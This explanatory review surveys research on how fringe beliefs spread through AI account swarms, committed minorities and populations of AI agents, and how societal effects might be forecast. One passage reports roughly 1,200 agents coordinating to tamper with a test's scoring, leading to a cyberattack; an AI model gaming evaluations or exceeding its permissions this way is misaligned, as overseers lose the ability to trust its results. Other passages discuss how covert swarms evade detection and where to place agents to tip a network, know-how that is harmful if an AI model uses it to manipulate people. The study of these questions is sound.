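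The researchers couldn't tell which tweets a follower had actually seen, so they assumed a probability $q$ of seeing each one. In a simple contagion, where each tweet seen has a probability $\rho$ of producing a retweet, the chance of a retweet after $N$ tweets would be $1-(1-\rho q)^N$. Their alternative model counted only the number of different accounts a follower had seen tweeting the hashtag. It fitted the data better at every value of $q$ they tried, even after a statistical penalty for its extra complexity. This suggests that five tweets from different accounts have more effect than five from the same account.

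However, followers chose how many bots to follow, and people who follow many unknown accounts may also retweet more readily. The simple model assumed that everyone was equally easy to persuade, so differences between people could have looked like reinforcement, as they did in the example of the sceptical and receptive circles. Retweeting a reminder about flu vaccination also requires very little conviction.

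Song and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to talk with one, three or five agents openly described as AI. Every group heard the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments. Each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents made no detectable difference on one of the two topics, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for several sources over one when exposure was equal, but its audience was AI agents.

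### How large a committed minority has to be

The accounts in a swarm can hold their position for as long as the operator wants, which makes them an ideal committed minority, a group that never stops advocating one position. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) showed that in a simple model such a minority can convert everyone else once it exceeds about 10% of the population. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population above that share but exponentially below it, so a smaller minority would effectively never convert a large society.

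People proved harder to sway. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members at random, showed both partners the same face and asked each to type a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

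In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, final adoption was at least 72%. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name took over only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues could explain the higher figure with a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. The model predicts a tipping point of 24.3% in a large population. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays well below 50%. The researchers warned that 25% is not a universal value, and other models give different thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when some members of the minority are more committed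 than others. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the required share approaches 50% in some settings.

These models usually keep the committed members in fixed positions. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let them move around the network, and in most cases even a small minority eventually converted everyone. AI accounts can move between communities more easily than people can. But everyone else in that model copies whichever behaviour has recently been most common around them, and cannot avoid the newcomers.

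Small communities are much easier targets because a swarm needs fewer accounts to make up a quarter of them. It would need 100 accounts in a forum with 300 real members, and about 333,000 in a network with a million real members.

### Why a name is different from a belief

The faces in Centola's game had no correct names, so the only reason to use a name was that other people used it. Players lost money whenever they met a confederate and kept to the old name. Someone who thinks astronauts walked on the moon loses nothing when a stranger disagrees, and can check the evidence or end the conversation. Players could also switch names without believing anything, and in the groups where the minority failed, everyone who had switched to the new name eventually switched back.

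The old name had also existed only since the start of the game. Centola and colleagues found in simulations that a bias towards the established name only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to replace it, but they did not test anything like a belief that people learned at school and have held for decades.

Saying what one believes is more like using a name, because the risk of ridicule depends on what other people say. A minority of 25% might therefore change what forum members feel free to write about the moon landings, while most of them still privately think the landings were real. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what it would take to convince them that the landings were faked.

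### When several AI agents agree

Experiments with factual questions come closer to testing belief. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people made predictions, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. People relied too much on the advice when the systems agreed, but a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. Giving the systems a more human manner did not increase conformity on average.

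If people respond to social media accounts in the same way, a swarm of AI accounts would have the most influence where nobody contradicts it. One real friend who says that the moon landings happened might undo much of the effect of many strangers who all say the landings were faked.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three GPT-4o agents at once. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. On questions of value, the pattern of agreement among the agents mattered less. This fits the idea that AI agents can add to a claim's credibility more easily than to its social acceptance.

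However, not everyone moved towards the agents' view, and the measure with the largest differences counted movement in either direction. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants inferred that they were working together and held their original view more strongly. Agents that seem coordinated could therefore strengthen the opinions they argue against.

In another version of the experiment, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two later switched to its side. Participants ended up more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter throughout, although some found the unexplained changes of mind suspicious. An experiment cited in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* found that watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences more than direct persuasion by the robot did. AI accounts can stage such changes of mind without anyone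 having been convinced.

### Groups that mix people and AI

In Lee and Lee's experiment, each participant was the only human in the conversation. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which 0% to 75% of the members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, anonymous partners described the same abstract shape and then saw how similar their descriptions were.

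| Share of AI agents | Agreement within the group, compared with all-human groups | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Probably the AI agents |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | People |
| 50% | 15% lower | People |
| 75% | 4% higher | People |

When AI agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in its final shared vocabulary, even though nobody had told them to promote anything. People initially resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but gradually accepted the agents' wording as it became more common in the group.

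The researchers then told the agents in such groups to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. The agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but agreement within the group fell by a further 10%. A stubborn minority of AI accounts might therefore split a community without persuading it. The experiment was small, with only three AI agents in the 12.5% condition, and describing a shape, like naming a face, is far from adopting a fringe belief.

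Adding AI members to a group doesn't necessarily make it more extreme. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results in which 25-member networks discussing a divisive topic ended up less polarised when about half the members were AI than when all were human. Most of the danger in a swarm of AI accounts presumably comes from what the accounts are instructed to do.

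Suspecting that an account is AI does not remove its influence. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that added a bot with accurate views to networks of people. Afterwards, 51% of people in those networks said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in networks without one, but the bot still moved beliefs towards the truth. People in its networks also tended to follow other humans whose views were close to the bot's, so it influenced which real people they heard from. A bot promoting a fringe belief might connect its readers with real believers in the same way, but the experiment tested only a truthful bot, and the truth may be easier to promote.

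### What covert campaigns have achieved

Real campaigns have had little success with fake crowds. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which received few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They did better with articles under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles.

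The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI grades such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, where Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign of wider spread. The Russian campaign was the first OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

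Campaigns that relied more on social media posts mostly did worse:

- A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed institute of experts. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company says that typical posts got few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.
- Accounts that probably originated in China posted about American technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI placed this activity in Category 1 and found little or no visible response to most posts.
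- The main X account of "Newstop Africa", part of another Russian campaign, had 172 followers in August 2025. OpenAI found no post with more than four retweets, though one of the campaign's videos had 63,300 views.

The material that spread furthest had help from someone with an audience or a reputation, such as an editor who accepted an article. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps campaigns produce more material but does not solve their main problem, which is getting it to people in a way that seems credible. Campaigns run by people have had the same problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Twitter operation around the 2016 American election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material and detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

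None of this evidence comes from a true swarm. OpenAI's report describes operators who used ChatGPT to speed up parts of an otherwise traditional campaign. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale, and expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it catches, and a swarm running on a freely available model would be harder for it to detect than one using OpenAI's own models. The record is good evidence that low-effort comments from unknown accounts achieve little, but accounts that had spent a year becoming trusted members of a community might do much better.

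### Strangers, friends and detection

Strangers can provide some reinforcement, as the anonymous "buddies" did in Centola's health-forum experiment, where nobody risked ridicule. But someone who doubts the moon landings may worry that colleagues will laugh at them. A hundred sympathetic strangers online don't change what those colleagues think, although the strangers could change what the doubter believes the colleagues think if they seem to represent the wider public.

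Brief attention from an unknown account appears to have little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from either an apparent human or an openly labelled bot, across 2,442 posts and comments. Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human. Neither kind of award made them more active afterwards, and bot awards described as given out by lottery made them less active. However, the accounts did not argue for anything or hold a conversation, whereas a swarm would do both.

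A swarm could also reach people through someone they trust. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe how this might happen in Mali and Ethiopia, where many people hear online claims second-hand, from radio programmes, teachers or religious leaders. By then, any clue that the claim came from fake accounts may have disappeared. The listener hears it from a real and familiar person, so scepticism about strangers gives no protection. But that person is only one source, and a listener who needs to hear the claim from two or three would also have to hear it from other people they trust.

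Detection mostly depends on finding accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. AI makes this harder by varying the wording and timing of posts, and genuine grassroots campaigns can also look coordinated. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect a continuing arms race, in which the realistic aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught. They add that platforms may have little incentive to look, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures their revenue depends on. Such accounts can last for months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months in the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView.

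Public suspicion may limit swarms even when detection fails, because people trust agreement among strangers less once they know how easily someone can fake it. But in the experiment with the truthful bot, more than a fifth of the people in networks without a bot thought they had met one. People who make that mistake may ignore real strangers, including those correcting a false belief. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think many users could retreat to private groups. It would be harder for fake accounts to enter a group whose members know one another offline, but a fringe belief already common in such a group would also meet fewer outside objections.

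## What happens when AI agents themselves adopt and repeat beliefs?

The accounts in a swarm keep to one position for as long as their operator wants, but many other AI agents have no fixed position. An assistant that reads the news and posts for its user, for example, bases its posts partly on what it has just read, some of which other agents may have written. Such an agent can pick up a claim from several sources and pass it on, so it has its own adoption threshold. Here, an agent "adopts" a belief if it accepts the claim when asked or repeats it to others, whether or not it believes anything as a person does.

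### Giving AI agents the same choices as people

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured agents' thresholds with two surveys that Americans had already taken. In one, participants repeatedly chose among three policies for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, or rejected all three. In the other, they chose among three new messaging apps, or rejected all three. The options differed in features such as cost and security, and in the percentage of the participant's friends who supported the policy or used the app.

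The team put the same choices to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, each time telling the model to answer as one of the original participants, whose age, education and income it described. From the answers they estimated a threshold for every person and every simulated person:

$$\tau = \frac{U_0 - U_A}{\gamma},$$

where $U_0$ is the value of leaving things as they are, $U_A$ is the value of the new option's features, and $\gamma$ is the value added by each percentage point of friends who have adopted. If someone's current app is worth 30 points more to them than a new one, and each percentage point of friends adds one point, 30% of their friends must switch first. If each percentage point adds two, 15% is enough.

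The models generally needed less social support than people did. In the policy survey, friends' support accounted for about 13% of the weight in people's choices, 32% in Gemini's and 51% in GPT-3.5's.

Hitz and colleagues then simulated the spread of policies and apps through friendship networks from 18 American schools, replacing some of the people with AI agents. With 20% GPT-3.5 agents and 1% of members chosen at random as first adopters, the policies received 1.14 times as much support on average as in all-human networks, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app.

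These totals include the agents themselves. If people had adopted the policies at the same rate as before, agents adopting at 1.7 times that rate would account for the whole increase, so the agents in the simulation may have persuaded few additional people. The app result is harder to explain this way because the agents would have had to switch at about seven times the human rate, which is impossible if more than 14% of people switched in the all-human networks.

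The simulated people also treated an AI agent as one more friend, which real people may not do. Both models are several generations old. The models were imitating particular people, so their low thresholds may reflect poor imitation, and an assistant that isn't imitating anyone might respond differently.

### How many endorsements an agent needs

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured how an agent's response changes with each additional endorsement. They told a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that it was a reasonable person called Morgan. They gave it a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and said how many of Morgan's ten peers had accepted it, while the others had expressed no opinion. For each number from zero to ten, they calculated how likely the model was to answer "adopt" rather than "decline".

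The resulting curve was S-shaped. The first few endorsements made little difference, and then the probability of adoption rose steeply, as in a complex contagion. Less plausible claims needed more endorsements. The table shows, for two repetitions of the experiment, how many of the ten peers had to accept a claim before the agent was more likely than not to accept it.

| | Plausible claim | Borderline claim | Implausible claim |
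|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature (Mistral-7B) | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Tomorrow's commute (Qwen2.5-3B) | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

How much support the agent needed depended as much on the source as on the claim. It needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible forecast, but 9.4 from unreliable peers. Its existing beliefs also mattered. After the researchers told it that a heat wave or a cold snap was under way, it needed more support to accept a forecast of 22°C.

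The threshold itself is a less impressive finding, because the researchers had partly written it into the instructions. They described Morgan as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accept it, unless it is clearly false. Under other instructions, an agent described as credulous accepted even implausible forecasts from a single peer, and one described as sceptical and independent never accepted any. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore set its threshold almost anywhere.

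Mistral accepted implausible forecasts only when virtually all its peers did. The claim that the moon landings were staged ought to count as highly implausible, because every large model was trained on a great deal of text about the landings, whereas no training data can include tomorrow's temperature. An ordinary assistant would therefore probably not spread the claim easily. An assistant whose user has told it to share the user's outlook might, and it could repeat the claim even if none of its peers had accepted it.

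An agent's threshold also depends on what it has to decide. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash abandoned an opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Yet Gemini 1.5 Flash was one of the two models that needed less support than people in the surveys. The results presumably differ because giving up a stated opinion is harder than picking a new app.

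A single peer can be enough to change an AI model's answer if it gives reasons. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and then reconsider after reading one other model's opposite answer and explanation. In most pairings, the probability of giving the other model's answer rose by more than half of the maximum possible increase. Small models often swayed much larger ones. Answering consistently did not protect a model from being swayed. One version of Google's Gemma gave the same answer ten times out of ten for 99.95% of the texts in the sarcasm test, but it was still the most easily swayed model.

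Judging sarcasm in a short text often takes guesswork, and when a model has only one peer, any disagreement it faces is unanimous. In 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the exchange also made the model more committed to its first answer. But the result weakens any general claim that AI agents need several sources before adopting a belief. They may need several when they see only how many others hold a view, and fewer when they see an argument.

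### The number or the share of contacts

Threshold models assume that people respond either to the number of their contacts who have adopted a belief or to the share who have. Researchers can find out which of these an AI agent responds to by asking it the same question hundreds of times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested Mistral-7B this way. The model was told to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and had to decide whether to reshare one of four posts about migration, the police or guns.

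The agent followed neither rule, because both the number and the proportion of its contacts who had shared a post affected its decision. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, it almost never did so. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts needed six or seven of them to share a post before it was more likely than not to do the same, and an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. Well-connected agents therefore needed more contacts to share a post but a smaller proportion of them, whereas in Watts's model everyone needs the same proportion.

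The content could matter more than either. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post defending the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Under the same conditions, it shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In a network where most agents had few contacts, the gun post could jump from 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the others spread only gradually as the researchers added more initial sharers. So among agents running the same model, one political post can spread almost as a simple contagion and another as a complex one. However, these agents had instructions to seek engagement, which gave them a reason to share posts regardless of what they would have said about them if asked.

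### Agreement that outlasts its cause

Banerjee and Moghaddas also connected 30 of their agents in networks. When a claim was plausible enough that it might or might not spread, it reached an average of 67% of the agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Claims also spread further in clustered networks with Mistral (83% against 65%) and when they were about commuting (62% against 48%), though the gaps were smaller. Wan and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for agents that a lone believer almost never persuades but several believers together almost always do. Chance also mattered, as the same claim sometimes took over a network and sometimes stopped spreading under identical conditions.

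They then let agents drop the belief as well as adopt it. They gradually increased the share of agents that would never abandon it, then reduced that share to zero. It took a considerable share of these agents to convert the whole group, but the group then kept the belief even after they were all gone. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its past as well as on the current pressure.

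The agreement lasts because an agent that reconsiders the belief sees that all its peers still hold it, and so keeps it too. The effect was strongest for implausible claims, which were the hardest to establish but nearly as hard to remove as plausible ones. If the same happened with a conspiracy theory, stopping the accounts that had promoted it would not reverse its spread.

But the agents could consult only one another. They couldn't check a thermometer the next day to answer the question about Boston. An assistant that can search the web for the moon landings has sources besides its peers, although other agents may have written some of them. The experiment also used only two small models, and 30 agents are too few to show how a large population would behave.

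### Tipping a population of agents

Large groups of agents have already agreed on joint plans outside such simulations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

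Passaro and colleagues studied how easily a few agents can redirect such a group. They used the naming game, in which partners gain points by choosing the same word. In human groups playing this game, committed minorities of about 25% had overturned the convention. An earlier study had recorded how four language models chose between two words after every possible sequence of recent encounters. Reusing those records let Passaro's team simulate thousands of agents without querying a model at every step. Once 10,000 simulated agents had settled on one word, the team made some of them use the other word permanently.

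In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the result depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed to change the convention |
|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% |
| Random positions | 16% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% |

An operator who knew the network would need about a sixth as many agents as one who placed them at random. Results varied greatly around the medians, depending on the model and the word. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while others survived until at least 95% of the population had committed to the alternative. For most models, a network was easier to tip than a group in which everyone could meet everyone, but agents using Meta's Llama were harder to move off their preferred words in a network.

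The required share also depends on which two conventions compete. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured this for words such as names of emotions. In a population of agents based on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. In another pair, one word displaced the other without a committed group, and no committed group of any size could bring the old word back. Agents earned the same points for any word they agreed on, so the difference came from the models' biases and how these built up through interaction.

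Moving the population to a third word first, and then to the target, sometimes required a smaller group than moving it directly. But for fewer than a tenth of the routes with one intermediate word was the combined size of the groups needed for the two steps smaller than the group needed for a direct move. A campaign might try something similar with a belief, first getting agents to accept that NASA retouched some photographs and then that it staged the moon landings.

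No one knows whether that would work, because one name for an emotion is no truer than another. If models favour some words this strongly when the choice doesn't matter, they may favour a well-documented account of history even more strongly. In that case, a committed minority would find it much harder to establish a fringe belief among agents than to remove one. The finding about position probably applies more readily to beliefs, since a well-connected agent reaches more agents whatever it repeats.

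### Where AI societies differ from human ones

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 freely available models with existing human results in five kinds of experiment. The models often began as people do and then diverged. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. People start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. Eight of the 11 models with enough data started at about the human level, but none finished at the human level, and seven gave more at the end than at the start.

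In the naming game, ten of the 12 models formed a convention, as human groups do. But agents based on at least five of them agreed from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, most models took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long to agree, though they still converged on a name they favoured from the start. Copies of one model can take up the same belief at the same time because they respond alike to the same text, like the people in Weber's example who all put up their umbrellas because of the rain. An observer could easily mistake this shared response for contagion.

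Committed minorities overturned the convention in seven models. Two of these tipped at 20% and the other five needed 30% or more, so none tipped within the human range of 21% to 25%. The two that tipped at 20% were close to the human result, however, because the groups had only 24 members and one agent changes the share by about four percentage points. In two further models, even a minority of 40% failed. The low thresholds in Hitz and colleagues' surveys are therefore not a general trait of AI agents, since some need a larger minority than people do to change a convention.

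Trivial changes to the instructions sometimes had large effects. Listing two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. In every experiment on agents described here, a threshold measured with one wording may not hold for another. Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the most capable systems may behave differently.

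AI agents and people can also respond differently to the same information. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes groups of 20 drivers, some human and some AI, in which the humans and AI agents responded to a warning in opposite ways. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, and concludes that emotion may not spread there quite as it does among people.

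### From agents to people

A belief that circulates only among agents adds no human believers. Suppose each believing person convinces 0.6 other people on average, and each believing agent convinces 0.6 other agents. If the two groups don't persuade each other, the belief dies out in both. If each believer also convinces an average of 0.5 members of the other group, the reproduction number for the mixed population is 1.1, and the belief keeps spreading. If agents never convince people, the reproduction number is 0.6, however many agents the people convince. But if the belief could sustain itself among agents, and agents convinced even a few people, they would provide the small, steady supply of outside adopters that Ruan and colleagues modelled.

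A belief could pass from agents to people through a summary, a post or a piece of advice. Someone who asks an assistant what people are saying about the moon landings may be told that many now doubt them, even though agents wrote most of the posts expressing doubt. This could influence the user more than a chatbot's own opinion, because a person's threshold depends on how many others seem to have adopted the belief. Agents that reshare posts would also raise the counts people see. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about a third of newly published text on the web.

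Each step is plausible, but none of these studies follows a false belief from a population of agents, through a summary or recommendation, to a person. The best evidence that agents' habits carry over to people comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which mixed groups of people and AI agents described an abstract shape. Groups led by people settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups that were three-quarters agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

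The agents had this influence partly because they all ran on the same model and so began with similar descriptions, while the people's differed. When the researchers used a weaker model, whose wording varied more from round to round, a group that was one-third AI agreed about as well as an all-human group. People were less willing to copy partners they took to be AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance disappeared in the groups with the most agents, but people there also agreed less with the group's final description. They seem to have gone along with the agents more than they were persuaded by them, which suggests agents might change what people say about a belief before they change what people think.

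Gaubert and colleagues studied a question closer to a real belief, whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. People and agents based on xAI's Grok took turns choosing a statement from their neighbours in a network and rewriting it. The people did not know which statements came from AI. After eight rounds, no statement in the mixed network denied the link.

However, the instructions were to choose the answer the group would most likely agree with, and each person took part only once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's own view changed. The researchers also ran the mixed network only once, so the result could be due to chance. The statements that survived matched the view that had a slight majority at the start. A fringe belief would start with almost no support, so the same process might remove it.

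## How could the effect on a whole society be forecast?

Experiments have measured how much a conversation changes one person's beliefs, how many people answer a chatbot's text, and how willing people are to repeat what it told them. Nobody has measured how many people in a country hold a fringe belief because of an AI, so a forecast has to combine these measurements, either by multiplying a few percentages or by simulating a society person by person.

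### Multiplying the steps

The simplest forecast divides the spread of a belief into steps. A person has to receive the message, engage with it, adopt the belief, keep it and pass it on. Chen and colleagues used the early steps to estimate the cost of persuading voters, building on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

Suppose a campaign has a chatbot text 100 million people to argue that the moon landings were staged.

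| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the text | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Engage, of those who reply | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Adopt the belief, of those who engage | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Still believe months later, of those who adopt | 15% | one third | 40% |
| Lasting believers | 135 | 8,500 | 160,000 |

In the middle column, 1.7 million people reply, 255,000 engage, 25,500 adopt the belief and 8,500 keep it. The middle column's reply rate comes from one campaign in the 2026 midterms. The low rate comes from the Wisconsin court election that Wisconsin Public Radio covered, and the high rate is the highest that a vendor of such chatbots claimed to NPR. The same vendor said that 10% to 20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts. The persistence figures roughly follow the rates at which AI's effects on political opinions faded.

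The adoption rates are guesses, and 10% is probably too high. When an AI promoted conspiracy theories to people who were unsure about them, only 7% moved 40 points or more towards belief. If 5% of the people who engaged were unsure, and the chatbot convinced 10% of them and nobody else, the middle estimate would fall from 8,500 to 425.

The last step is onward spread. If each believer convinces $R$ others on average, $S$ believers convince $SR$ people, who convince $SR^2$ more, and so on. When $R$ is below 1, the total is

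$$S + SR + SR^2 + \dots = \frac{S}{1-R}.$$

The 8,500 believers become 17,000 if $R$ is 0.5 and 85,000 if it is 0.9. These totals count everyone who ever adopts the belief, including people who later drop it. At $R = 0.9$, reaching 90% of the total takes 21 rounds of persuasion, or three and a half years if each round takes two months.

A small error in $R$ changes the forecast much more when $R$ is close to 1. Raising $R$ from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 11% to the total number of believers, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total. An AI that made believers' friends easier to convince would raise $R$, so even if it never started a conversation about the belief, it could add more believers than an AI that recruited strangers.

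$R$ is also hard to estimate. Once a cascade has ended, the share of believers who did not get the belief from other believers should be $1-R$, so researchers could in principle estimate $R$ by counting them. But when the two programs classified the same uses of the yellow vest hashtag in France, one labelled 79% of adoptions as spontaneous and the other 6%. Those shares imply an $R$ of 0.21 or 0.94, which would turn 8,500 believers into about 11,000 or 142,000.

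The formula also assumes that $R$ stays the same as the belief spreads. If people adopt a belief only after hearing it from two friends, $R$ is low while believers are scattered and rises as they have more friends in common. $R$ could start well below 1 and later rise above it. The formula would then no longer apply, and the belief would keep spreading until no one is left to convince.

### An assistant with 100 million users

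The campaign loses 98% of its audience at the first step, but a company that already has 100 million users would avoid that loss. If its assistant shifted their opinion by one percentage point, a million people would change their minds, over 100 times the campaign's middle estimate.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also estimates a one-point shift in "votes" on basic income after eight weeks of covert argument, with an interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 100 million users, the result could therefore be anything from 1.6 million people lost to 3.7 million gained. The estimate covers everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including the 40% who never encountered the subject, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by a separate figure for reach. It leaves out onward spread. With $R$ at 0.5, the interval would double, to between 3.2 million lost and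 7.4 million gained.

Basic income is a mainstream policy, and the experimenters paid people to use the chatbot, so these totals can't be used to forecast beliefs about the moon landings. But they show that the size of the audience can matter more than skill at persuasion. Across a large enough audience, even an effect too small for a large experiment to detect could convert more people than an entire texting campaign.

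### Thresholds estimated from choices

Unlike a chain of percentages, a threshold model allows for differences between people, but using one requires knowing their thresholds. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) estimated these from the surveys on carbon policies and messaging apps that Hitz and colleagues later gave to AI models. About 300 Americans took each survey and made 14 or 15 choices, which was enough to estimate a threshold for each person and option. The researchers then assigned these thresholds to simulated people in real friendship networks, had a few of them adopt first, and counted how many others followed.

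The researchers tested the thresholds by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were clearly more accurate than those from random thresholds, though that is a low bar. The researchers did not compare the simulated spread with a real case, but suggested doing so in future research.

The surveys did show that social influence matters much more for some choices than for others. Tanase and colleagues called a person susceptible to an option if some level of adoption among friends would change their decision. This was true in 61% of cases for messaging apps but only 20% for carbon policies. In the other 80%, people would have supported or rejected the policy whatever their friends did. If conspiracy theories are more like policies than apps, most people have no social threshold for an AI to lower. An AI could still move some people from rejecting a theory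 whatever their friends believe to a point where their friends' beliefs could change their decision.

The same method could estimate how much an AI changes someone's threshold. Suppose a person values the status quo 30 points more than a new belief, and each percentage point of their friends who hold the new belief adds one point to its appeal. Their threshold is then 30%. If a conversation with an AI makes the belief 10 points more attractive, the threshold falls to 20%. For someone who gives friends half as much weight, the same conversation lowers it from 60% to 40%. The same amount of persuasion therefore lowers thresholds most among people who care least about what their friends think, although their thresholds also start higher.

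Tanase and colleagues also used the model to work out whom a campaign should recruit first. When the cost of recruiting someone depended only on that person's preferences, the best choice was the person with the most low-threshold friends, rather than the person with the most friends overall. An operator with good survey data could therefore spread a belief more cheaply than one who knew only the network.

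These forecasts depend on people's answers about hypothetical friends. The surveys also showed respondents exactly what share of their friends had adopted the product, which people often have to guess in real life. The simulations keep preferences fixed while the product spreads, so they leave out backlash, fact-checking and boredom.

### Why good data may not be enough

Near a tipping point, a threshold forecast can be far off even if every answer is accurate. In the earlier example, thresholds averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and adoption stopped at 4%. If the average had been just 0.35 points lower, nearly everyone would have adopted.

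Suppose researchers survey 300 people from that population, measure each threshold perfectly and fit a bell curve to the results. Because of chance differences in who takes part, about 37% of these surveys would wrongly forecast near-universal adoption. With 10,000 people, about 3% would. But a larger survey doesn't correct a consistent bias in people's answers. If people understate the share of friends they need by half a percentage point on average, even a survey of the whole population would give the wrong forecast.

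Averaging the possible outcomes would be misleading. A 63% chance of 4% adoption and a 37% chance of 100% adoption average to about 40%, a level at which adoption would never settle in this model. A more useful forecast would give the chance of each outcome and how far thresholds would have to fall to tip the population into full adoption.

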